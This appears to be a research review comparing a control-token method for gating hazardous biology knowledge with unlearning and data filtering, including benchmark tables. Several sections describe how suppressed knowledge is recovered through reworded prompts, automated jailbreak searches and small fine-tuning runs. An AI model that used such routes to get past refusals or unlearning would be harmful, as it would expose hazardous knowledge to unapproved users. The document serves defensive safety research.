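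The first round of fine-tuning used questions about famous people, with each name replaced by a made-up alias. The training data also included separate definitions stating which person an alias stood for. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the other never did. In a second round, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. These were all true, but some carried the reliable tag and others the unreliable one. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had fitted both kinds of definition equally well in training, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag.

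The effect was small, though stronger in larger models. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this exception.

Token Inoculation uses a different order, in which the model trains on the marked papers before fine-tuning gives the token a use. The effect might appear later, if a developer updated the model with new marked papers. By then the model would have learned that [ino] comes before correct answers to hazardous questions, so it might learn new hazardous facts more thoroughly. This would benefit approved users, but the model would also have more to reveal if its refusals failed.

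### Would any fixed pattern do?

Token Inoculation is based on inoculation prompting, and one criticism of that technique is relevant to marking the pretraining text. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) argue that some of the technique's reported success comes from a simpler effect, which they call conditionalization. If every training example contains the same phrase, the model may learn to show the trained behaviour only when that phrase is present. Researchers then test the model without the phrase, see less of the unwanted behaviour, and attribute the reduction to the meaning of the instruction.

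Riché and Warncke examined seven set-ups from earlier work on inoculation prompting, all concerned with behaviour. In several of them, an irrelevant sentence in the training prompts also suppressed some of what the model had learned. They then replaced the fixed instruction with many paraphrases, so that the model had no single phrase to associate with what it learned. The wanted behaviour often came back, but so did much of the unwanted behaviour.

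The meaning of the instruction still seems to matter. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that, in models with 6.9 billion weights, instructions describing the bad trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo instructions did. Some of the protection remained even when the instruction was present at test time, which conditionalization alone would not explain.

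A switch is meant to make behavior conditional on a token, but the criticism raises the possibility that any fixed token would work without marking the pretraining text. Lee and colleagues reply that their unmarked version is the control that Riché and Warncke recommend. Hazardous accuracy fell by 42 points without marks and by 61 with them. Fine-tuning with a token that had no prior link to biology therefore produced about two thirds of the reduction, and the rest depended on the marks.

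This answers part of the criticism by showing that marks help, but it doesn't show that they help because they sit in front of hazardous sentences. A stricter control would put the same number of marks in front of randomly chosen sentences. The version with 86% of sentences marked had far more marks than the best version and did worse, which hints that the number of marks alone doesn't explain the benefit. There is also some evidence from behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) found that a new token reduced misalignment less when the documents introducing it were about harmless subjects such as baking, though it still had some effect.

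The control also covers only the Qwen models, where the embedding of [ino] started as the average of 14 existing special tokens. For Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B, Lee and colleagues started with the average of eight words, including "virus", "pathogen" and "pandemic". In those two models, the token was already associated with biology before it marked any text, so marking the text may have contributed less.

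### Marking from the first step of pretraining

Nobody appears to have marked hazardous knowledge from the start of pretraining and then locked it with refusals. The closest experiment concerns harmful behaviour. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, using the harm tag, rewritten text and refusal dialogues that Maini and colleagues developed. They introduced these at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

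The best point in pretraining to introduce the tag depended on how the model generated text. When generation used the tag to steer away from harmful continuations, models trained with it from the beginning were usually the safest, although models that started later were more resistant to automatically generated jailbreaks. The internal activity of models trained with the tag from the beginning also separated harmful from safe text most cleanly. With ordinary generation, introducing the tag 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining often worked better.

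Starting earlier also meant more training on the safety data, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues note that more of this data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own.

Even so, the late-start models differ from Qwen, the model Lee and colleagues used to test Token Inoculation. The late-start models had trained only on safe text before the tags were introduced, whereas Qwen had already learned hazardous biology from unmarked text. The experiment therefore can't show whether earlier training on unmarked hazardous text weakens the link between the knowledge and the token.

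Research on quality labels suggests that early marking would help. Cui and colleagues found that these labels raised average scores by 5.6 points in pretraining from scratch, but by less than two points in fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning data being more uniform in quality. Their labels had five levels, however, while [ino] only separates hazardous text from everything else. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only fine-grained tags speed up pretraining, so a developer shouldn't expect the token to make the model learn faster.

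Finding every copy of a hazardous fact would be difficult, because the same fact may appear in a research paper, a textbook and a news story. The cooldown experiment suggests that a modest amount of untagged text can also make knowledge learned under tags available without them.

Marking the text late also makes it easier to redraw the line between hazardous and harmless biology, which differs from one service to another and will change as the science does. A developer who marks the text in continued pretraining can redraw the line by repeating a stage of at most 31 million tokens, while one who marked it from the first step might have to repeat all of pretraining.

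## How does it compare with unlearning after training?

Unlearning is the main alternative for a developer who has already trained a model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the unwanted text. Retraining from scratch without that text would achieve this, but it usually costs too much, so unlearning methods fine-tune the existing model instead. Lee and colleagues compared Token Inoculation with four unlearning methods. On Qwen2.5-14B, the best of the four reduced accuracy on hazardous questions to the level of guessing, but it destroyed much more of the model's virology knowledge than Token Inoculation did.

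### Gradient ascent and NPO

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It takes a set $F$ of hazardous texts, called the forget set, and adjusts the weights to make those texts less probable. The loss to minimise is

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. This loss has no lowest value, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The pressure on the weights doesn't ease off either. A model computes the probability $p$ of a token from a score $z$, and

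$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p,$$

so gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already stopped predicting. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, general ability quickly dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Lee and colleagues had the same trouble. At high learning rates, their model scored zero on both hazardous biology and virology, and at low ones gradient ascent had no effect.

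Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, adds a brake. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation by deleting the preferred response, which leaves only a response to avoid. Let $r$ be the probability of a text under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big],$$

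which cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

This weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the text becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.5$, a text that has become a hundred times less probable has a weight of 0.18, so training does little to lower its probability further. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.77 and the method is close to plain gradient ascent. Lee and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.5. On TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results with NPO even when the model had to forget half of its training data, while earlier methods had struggled to forget a tenth.

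### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the model's internal activity instead of the probabilities of its outputs. Li and colleagues developed it alongside the WMDP benchmark. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activations at token $t$ in one chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ the activations at the same place in a frozen copy of the original model. RMU minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in B}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2,$$

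where $B$ is a set of benign texts and $u$ is a random direction of length one that stays fixed throughout training. The number $c$ sets how far to push in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The left-hand term pulls the activations for every hazardous token towards the same point, far from where they started. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing the enlarged activations. The right-hand term holds the activations for benign text in place. Training needs to change only three layers, which saves memory on large models.

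The benign text is WikiText, so nothing in the loss specifically protects virology. Li and colleagues chose WikiText over WMDP's general biology papers because RMU worked better when the benign text was very different from the hazardous text. Similar text could teach the model the hazardous material again. This choice probably explains much of the damage RMU does to neighbouring subjects.

RMU works on models larger than those in the Token Inoculation experiments. Li and colleagues applied it to Yi-34B, which has 34 billion weights. The model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, while its average on MMLU fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%.

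### Results on five models

Lee and colleagues tuned RMU and NPO on each of their five models. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy on WMDP-Bio and the second is general accuracy:

| Model | Token Inoculation | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.9 / 74.2 | 22.9 / 72.7 | 44.8 / 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.4 / 71.0 | 33.5 / 69.0 | 55.6 / 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.4 / 49.8 | 28.0 / 56.0 | 45.7 / 57.1 |
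| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.2 / 56.2 | 37.0 / 51.6 | 54.7 / 62.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.1 / 74.1 | 29.7 / 52.0 | 18.7 / 16.8 |

NPO did poorly on every model. It left most of the hazardous accuracy in place on four models and ruined Phi-4-14B. RMU did much better. On Qwen2.5-14B it nearly matched Token Inoculation on both hazardous and general accuracy, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it kept six points more general accuracy. NPO also kept more general accuracy than Token Inoculation on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1-8B, but mainly because it had removed so little hazardous knowledge.

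On Qwen2.5-14B, RMU had an SU-F1 of 0.688, compared with 0.831 for Token Inoculation. The gap is much wider than it looks in the table because SU-F1 measures utility on virology alone. RMU's SU-F1 and hazardous accuracy together imply that its virology accuracy fell from 53.6% to about 36%, compared with 48.2% for Token Inoculation. RMU therefore preserved most general knowledge but reduced the model's virology score by a third, which barely shows in the general average.

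### What would a perfectly forgetful model score?

SU-F1 puts unlearning at a disadvantage, because a model that knows nothing about hazardous biology still gets a quarter of the four-option questions right by guessing. Suppose that unlearning removed all of Qwen2.5-14B's hazardous knowledge and did no other damage. Its accuracy on WMDP-Bio would fall from 79.2% to 25% and its virology accuracy would not change:

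$$S = 1 - \frac{25}{79.2} = 0.684, \qquad U = 1, \qquad \text{SU-F1} = \frac{2 \times 0.684 \times 1}{0.684 + 1} \approx 0.81.$$

Token Inoculation scored 0.831, higher than this ideal result, which is possible because refusals can take a model below 25%. On each of the other four models, Token Inoculation scored lower than perfect forgetting would, which is between 0.76 and 0.80 depending on the model.

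But guessing helps an unlearned model on the virology test, too. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

By this estimate, the original model could answer 72% of the hazardous questions and 38% of the virology questions without guessing. After RMU, those figures fell to practically zero and about 14%, so RMU removed essentially all the hazardous knowledge that the test can detect and more than three fifths of the virology knowledge. With both corrections, RMU's safety rises to 1 and its utility falls to about 0.37, for an SU-F1 of about 0.55. RMU therefore scored lower than the token on Qwen2.5-14B because it damaged virology knowledge, not because of the guessing floor.

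The ranking is less certain for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Token Inoculation scored 0.725 and RMU 0.662. RMU's hazardous accuracy of 28.0% is close to guessing. Correcting the safety half alone would raise RMU's score to about 0.86, well above Token Inoculation's. Correcting the virology half would lower it again, by an amount that depends on the model's original virology score. RMU also has higher general accuracy, so it is hard to say which method is better at that size.

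### Written answers

A test with no answer options largely avoids this problem, since a model is unlikely to guess a written answer correctly. When Lee and colleagues had the models write their answers, Token Inoculation scored 0.868 and RMU 0.759, almost the same as plain refusal training at 0.760. NPO scored 0.270. Perfect forgetting would score close to 1 on this test, so RMU could have outscored Token Inoculation.

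The test wasn't entirely even, because Lee and colleagues retrained Token Inoculation and plain refusal for written answers but reused the RMU and NPO models they had tuned on multiple choice. RMU also gave only eight fewer correct virology answers out of 166, in a single run.

The models differed much more in how they failed than in their scores. The model unlearned with RMU refused 0.4% of the hazardous questions, answered 8.4% correctly and got 91.2% wrong, with no sign that anything was missing. The Token Inoculation model refused 87.9%.

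This also affects people with harmless questions. The RMU model refused none of the virology questions and got about 75% wrong, while the original model got 66% wrong. The Token Inoculation model refused 30% and got about 40% wrong. A student would find the refusals annoying but might prefer them to confident wrong answers.

### Wrong answers with dangerous detail

Wrong answers can still help a person planning harm, so Lee and colleagues had three language models judge every response to the hazardous questions. Each judge received the question and the response but not the correct answer. It flagged the response if it found procedures, conditions, quantities, materials or details about a specific agent that could help someone produce or enhance a biological hazard. A response counted as actionable if at least one judge flagged it.

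The judges also rated the correct answers themselves. At least two of them considered the correct answer actionable for 142 of the questions, and Lee and colleagues report these separately:

| Model | Actionable, all hazardous questions | Actionable, the 142 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 88.7% |
| NPO | 16.9% | 39.4% |
| RMU | 13.8% | 38.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Plain refusal training | 3.5% | 2.8% |

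Lee and colleagues repeated the second comparison with looser and stricter ways of choosing the questions. Token Inoculation stayed at 13.8% or less, while RMU and NPO never went below 33.7%.

These figures are better evidence of how often a model gives specific detail than of how much harm it would enable. A single judge could flag a response, which catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. The judges had no answer key, so an invented procedure could count as much as a real one. NPO's model got only 0.7% of the 142 questions right, yet the judges flagged 39.4% of its responses. Wrong instructions might waste an attacker's time, or they might contain enough correct detail to help. Biologists would have to check the flagged details to find out.

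The measure also favours models that refuse, because a refusal contains almost no detail to flag. The Token Inoculation model refused all but 12.1% of the hazardous questions. If all the flagged responses came from that group, the judges flagged over half of the answers the model gave. For RMU, the share was about one in seven. When the Token Inoculation model did answer, it was correct about 44% of the time, as often as the original model. Token Inoculation therefore fails much less often than RMU, but its failures give the user the original model's knowledge. Plain refusal training has the same weakness, since it also leaves the knowledge in place.

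### How easily does unlearned knowledge come back?

Low accuracy after unlearning may mean that knowledge has been suppressed rather than removed. One way to check is to reword the questions. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with reworded WMDP-Bio questions. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, and rewording did not raise it much. ELM also lowered accuracy to about 30% on the original questions, but one simple change to the prompt raised it to 57.3%.

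Even RMU may leave some of the knowledge in the model. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers in that study were in the required format, and about 40% of those were correct, which is better than guessing. But simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could not recover the answers.

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used stronger attacks, including automated jailbreak searches, and recorded the highest accuracy that any of them achieved. They also had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe biology questions on subjects close to the hazardous ones. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

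| Method | Asked directly | Best attack | General MMLU | Nearby safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |

RMU and SimNPO look equally safe when someone asks hazardous questions directly. Under attack, SimNPO's model recovered most of its original accuracy on those questions, while RMU's recovered almost none. But RMU also reduced the model's general accuracy by a third and left it no better than guessing on the nearby safe questions. RMU did less damage on Zephyr-7B, where general accuracy fell by only a point, to 57.6%, but accuracy on the nearby questions still fell from 98% to 47%. The best attack on that model reached 36.4% accuracy on the hazardous questions.

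No human expert checked the biology questions that GPT-5.2 wrote. The original Llama model got all 100 right, so these questions are probably easier than the hazardous ones. That makes the losses more worrying, since unlearning seems to have removed knowledge of fairly easy, harmless biology.

Further training is a harder test than rewording, but training a model on hazardous text might teach it the material afresh. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. The tester divides the forgotten facts into two groups, trains the model on one and asks about the other. If accuracy on the second group rises, the knowledge was probably still there. The paper cites earlier work in which relearning attacks recovered more than 88% of what good unlearning methods had removed.

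Other recent results point the same way:

- Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B a small, fixed amount of retraining. RMU's model regained 27 percentage points of hazardous accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity.
- In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a Zephyr-7B model treated with NPO went from 26% on WMDP-Bio to 51% after three passes through a small training set. With 60 training samples, it reached 63%.
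- A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes an experiment in which ten examples on unrelated subjects restored most of what RMU had suppressed. Material that has nothing to do with biology can hardly have taught the model biology.
- *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tried a range of well-known methods and found none that could prevent relearning once the attacker had tuned the learning rate.

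A model that resists retraining hasn't necessarily lost the knowledge cleanly. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments, models treated with gradient ascent or two other destructive methods regained at most about one point, because the methods had damaged them too badly for a little training to repair. Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much each method changed the weights' response to different kinds of text. RMU's change was 7.1% on hazardous text, 6.0% on harmless text from the same fields and 0.2% on general text. By this measure, RMU targets the right fields but barely separates hazardous from harmless knowledge within them.

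RMU did little to slow an attacker down in two studies, though the amount of training the attacker needed varied greatly between them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed general biology from a model with 254 million weights. RMU's effect was gone after 13 million tokens of biology text, while models that had never trained on the biology articles took at least 85 million to recover. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in a model with about a billion weights. Undoing data filtering alone took 0.10 million tokens, and undoing filtering followed by RMU took 0.15 million. The totals aren't comparable between the studies because they used different training data and criteria for recovery.

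To make a model relearn the knowledge, someone needs either permission to fine-tune it or a copy of its weights. Li and colleagues note that a company serving a closed model can apply unlearning after any customer's fine-tuning, just before it puts the model online. For such a company, the prompting results matter more, and RMU did rather well in those. The relearning results matter most for models that anyone can download, and a token can't protect those models either.

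### Newer unlearning methods

RMU, NPO and SimNPO all date from 2024, and gradient ascent is older still. Researchers have since proposed many alternatives, and several of them report better results than these baselines:

- *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) trains the model towards chosen safe responses instead of leaving it to produce whatever comes out. Hazardous biology accuracy fell from 63.6% to 27.3%, while accuracy on adjacent MMLU subjects fell only from 64.9% to 63.9%.
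- *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower hazardous accuracy than RMU on two small models, with slightly higher general accuracy.
- *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses a model's unsupported or unstable answers to find where to intervene. It brings hazardous accuracy close to guessing and preserves general accuracy better than more aggressive methods do.
- *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after RMU. On a model with 3 billion weights, this reduced how much knowledge returned under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning.
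- The method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* held the NPO-treated model to 36% on WMDP-Bio after training on 60 samples, compared with 63% without it.

Glarou and Jaggi moved the unlearning into pretraining. They trained on filtered data and inserted one step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 ordinary steps. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to restore the medical knowledge, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here it did little harm to general ability, perhaps because ordinary training could repair the damage between steps.

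Nobody appears to have compared any of these newer methods with a control token. The result for training towards safe responses matters most for Token Inoculation, because it suggests that a model can undergo unlearning without losing much neighbouring knowledge. If the same were true of Qwen2.5-14B, and of virology specifically, the token would lose its main advantage over RMU.

All such comparisons warrant caution, including the one by Lee and colleagues. In the paper on safe responses, RMU reduced the model's general accuracy from 57.7% to 23.0%, which is worse than guessing. When Li and colleagues, who invented RMU, tested it on three models, each lost between one and two points. RMU's results depend heavily on its settings and on the model, and researchers who propose a new method have less reason to tune an old one well. A fair test would let the developers of each method tune it on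 the same model, then score all the methods on written answers and under attack.

### Removing knowledge or controlling access to it

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, whereas a control token is meant only to suppress it. In practice, unlearning often only suppresses knowledge too. If the unlearning worked well, though, an outsider who gets past the safeguard may extract less from an unlearned model than from one with a control token. RMU's resistance to prompt attacks suggests that unlearning does offer this benefit, at least against outsiders who cannot retrain the model.

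If a company has no customers who need hazardous biology, the token's main benefit is that it damages the model's knowledge of virology less than unlearning does. A better unlearning method could offer the same benefit without leaving the hazardous knowledge in the weights. If the company does have such customers, unlearning means running the original model alongside the unlearned one, as Li and colleagues proposed. That requires a second deployment but gives approved users an unaltered model. With a token, the company runs one model for everyone and has to trust it to refuse hazardous requests from unapproved users.

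A developer could also combine the two by unlearning the few facts that no customer should get and putting the rest of the field behind a token. Current unlearning methods may not be precise enough. RMU removed more than three fifths of Qwen2.5-14B's virology knowledge along with the hazardous material, and the virologists who would receive the token would miss that knowledge most.

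## Is it better to keep the knowledge than never to teach it?

A developer can filter hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining text, so that the model never learns it, rather than remove it from a finished model. The argument for filtering is that nobody can extract knowledge the model never had. Lee and colleagues argue, however, that a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about the answers it has to withhold, so a model that never learned hazardous biology should be worse at telling hazardous questions from harmless ones.

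### Training on wrong answers

To test their claim, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on hazardous answers at five levels of accuracy, with five runs per level using different random seeds. At the highest level all the answers were correct, and at the lowest only 30% were, barely above the 25% expected from random letters. Every run started from the same checkpoint, taken after continued pretraining on marked text, and used the same general examples, refusals and training settings. Only the answers that followed [ino] changed between levels.

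Runs with higher accuracy on hazardous questions when the token was present also tended to have higher refusal selectivity, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. (A rank correlation is 1 if the runs fall in the same order on both measures and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.) The correlation was 0.68 over 15 runs when the hazardous answers were about 84 words long. The trend was weaker but in the same direction when the answers were a single sentence.

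Lee and colleagues randomly assigned a level to each run, but their main correlation uses the accuracy that the run achieved. Achieved accuracy also depends on how well a run happened to go, which could produce both higher accuracy and better-aimed refusals without one causing the other. For the long answers, they also report the correlation with the assigned level. This stricter comparison gives a correlation of 0.52 (p = 0.045), which only just meets the usual threshold for significance. For the main experiment, they report only the correlation with achieved accuracy.

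They also excluded runs by outcome. A run counted only if it refused more than 10% of the hazardous questions and fewer than 50% of the virology questions, and selectivity is calculated from those same two rates. The rule removed one run of 25, which sounds harmless, but one run can matter in a sample this small. For $n$ runs, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

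where $d_i$ is the difference between run $i$'s two ranks. If the missing run had the highest accuracy and the lowest selectivity of all, restoring it would lower the correlation from 0.54 to about 0.36, which could easily be chance in 25 runs. If it fitted the trend perfectly, the correlation would rise to about 0.59.

A bigger problem is that the experiment may not have changed what the model knows. Qwen learned its biology in pretraining, and training on up to 1,400 wrong letters is unlikely to have erased it. That training may only have taught the model to answer unreliably after the token. Wrong answers also make the training data noisier, and noise alone might blur the line between questions to answer and questions to refuse. Putting the same number of wrong answers into the general questions would have helped test this. None of the runs used a model that had never learned hazardous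 biology, so the experiment compares good answers with bad ones rather than a model that has the knowledge with one that lacks it.

### Two models with the same knowledge

The analysis of which questions the models refuse has a similar limitation. Qwen2.5-14B refused 97 of 166 virology questions after plain refusal training but only 33 after Token Inoculation. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the inoculated model basing its refusals on the answer it would have given.

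Both versions, however, started from the same checkpoint, with the same knowledge of biology. The one with plain refusal training still refused most of the virology questions, so keeping the knowledge isn't enough to make refusals precise. The improvement came from training the model to produce the hazardous answers alongside the refusals. This is a narrower claim than "a model must know what it refuses", but a filtered model could not be trained that way without learning some of the missing knowledge.

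### Does toxic text make toxicity easier to control?

Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which unwanted text in pretraining made a model easier to control. The clearest example is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind WMDP), which concerns toxic behaviour, not knowledge.

Their argument starts from the way a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal activity, and because there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length one, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

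$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that rare features were more entangled than common ones, and that adding examples of the rare features reduced their entanglement. A model that has seen little toxic text might likewise store toxicity in a direction shared with unrelated concepts. Pushing the model's activity away from toxicity would then disturb those concepts too.

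They tested this on versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The amount of clean web text stayed constant, and they added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then applied steering, which shifts the activity of selected parts of the network along the toxicity direction while the model writes. An automatic scorer rated the output from 0 to 100, and prediction loss on ordinary text measured the damage to general ability:

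| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained on some toxic text was more toxic before steering, but weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did much less damage. About 10% toxic text worked best. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

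The benefit of adding toxic text to pretraining depended on the method of control. With direct preference optimisation, adding 10% toxic text lowered the final toxicity score from 38.9 to 27.5. With supervised fine-tuning, which Token Inoculation uses, the score fell only from 39.3 to 37.6. Under strong steering, an automated jailbreak search succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the model pretrained without the toxic text and on 38.5% against the model pretrained with it, a gap small enough to be chance.

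Similarly, Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests. It is doubtful that any of this applies to facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that exposure to bad text helps only with propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with a harmful request. Propensities don't require precise knowledge, so a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. A scientific fact comes from a few documents, and a model that never trains on them will mostly lack it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

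O'Brien and colleagues call this a hypothesis, but it explains how both sets of results could be right. A filtered model may be more willing to help with a weapon but less able to. A test that counts compliance would rate it more dangerous, while one that checks whether the answers are correct would rate it safer.

### Models that never learned the facts

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the biology in WMDP as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They had a language model list telltale terms from WMDP's biology papers. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The other filter sent such documents from the final phase of training to a classifier, which decided whether to drop them. Neither filter noticeably reduced ability in unrelated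 subjects, and filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

They also found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model with no knowledge of hazardous biology can therefore score well above 25%, which complicates comparisons that use 25% as the baseline for ignorance. To address this, they kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it gave to each. The filtered models scored at chance on that version.

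An attacker who has the weights can try to teach a filtered model the knowledge it missed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WMDP's biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best post-training methods they tested. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activity on hazardous text, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

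The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of getting suitable text might. The WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as the proxy for hazardous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. A small classifier labelled each token in the pretraining text. Their removal method replaced every medical token with a special "hidden" token and left those positions out of the loss. Their masking method left medical tokens visible but did not train the model to predict them. Token Inoculation also uses a special token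 and a masked loss, but uses them to keep the knowledge accessible.

Their main measure is a loss of compute efficiency. Suppose that a filtered model trained with an amount of computing $C_f$ reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an ordinary model would need only $C_b$ to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

$$\frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

Among the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the one trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing, a slowdown of more than 7,000. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When Rathi and Radford asked the masked model how adults usually get botulism, its answer gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

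In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi added gradient ascent to document filtering, and the combination also worked better in larger models. Undoing it took about 3 times as many medical tokens as undoing filtering alone in a model with 113 million weights, and 20 times as many in one with about a billion.

| | Proxy for hazardous knowledge | Largest model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology covered by WMDP | 6.9 billion weights | Resists up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning |
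| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion weights | 7,000-fold loss of compute efficiency |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion weights | 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone |

These results are hard to compare. The 7,000-fold figure measures how slowly a model learns medicine in pretraining, and an attacker can restore the knowledge with far less effort than that figure might suggest. Glarou and Jaggi undid token removal in their largest model with 0.23 million tokens of medical text, about twice as many as they needed to undo document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, token removal took almost nine times as long to undo as document filtering.

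Filtering withstood 300 million tokens in one study and only 0.10 million in another, probably mostly because the studies define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi count the tokens needed for the model to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model does, whereas O'Brien and colleagues ask it questions. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical articles long before it learns many facts. Consistent with this, Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest model for about eight times as long as it took to undo DETER, and the model still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone. But every method they tried eventually failed by their measure, and even the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo DETER are only 0.01% of what the model had trained on.

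### Can a filtered model learn to refuse?

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model has to know a subject to refuse questions about it. They fine-tuned chat versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions and answer everyday requests, then tested them on new examples of both. They repeated the training with three seeds.

The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of everyday requests. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did poorly, refusing everyday requests almost as often as health questions. It did better when the models had to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, so that failure may partly depend on the form of the refusal.

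This is strong evidence against the general claim that ignorance makes refusal harder. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to distinguish material it was trained on from material it wasn't. Toxicity is different because most of the words in a toxic sentence also appear in clean text, so the model has to distinguish toxic uses of those words from harmless ones.

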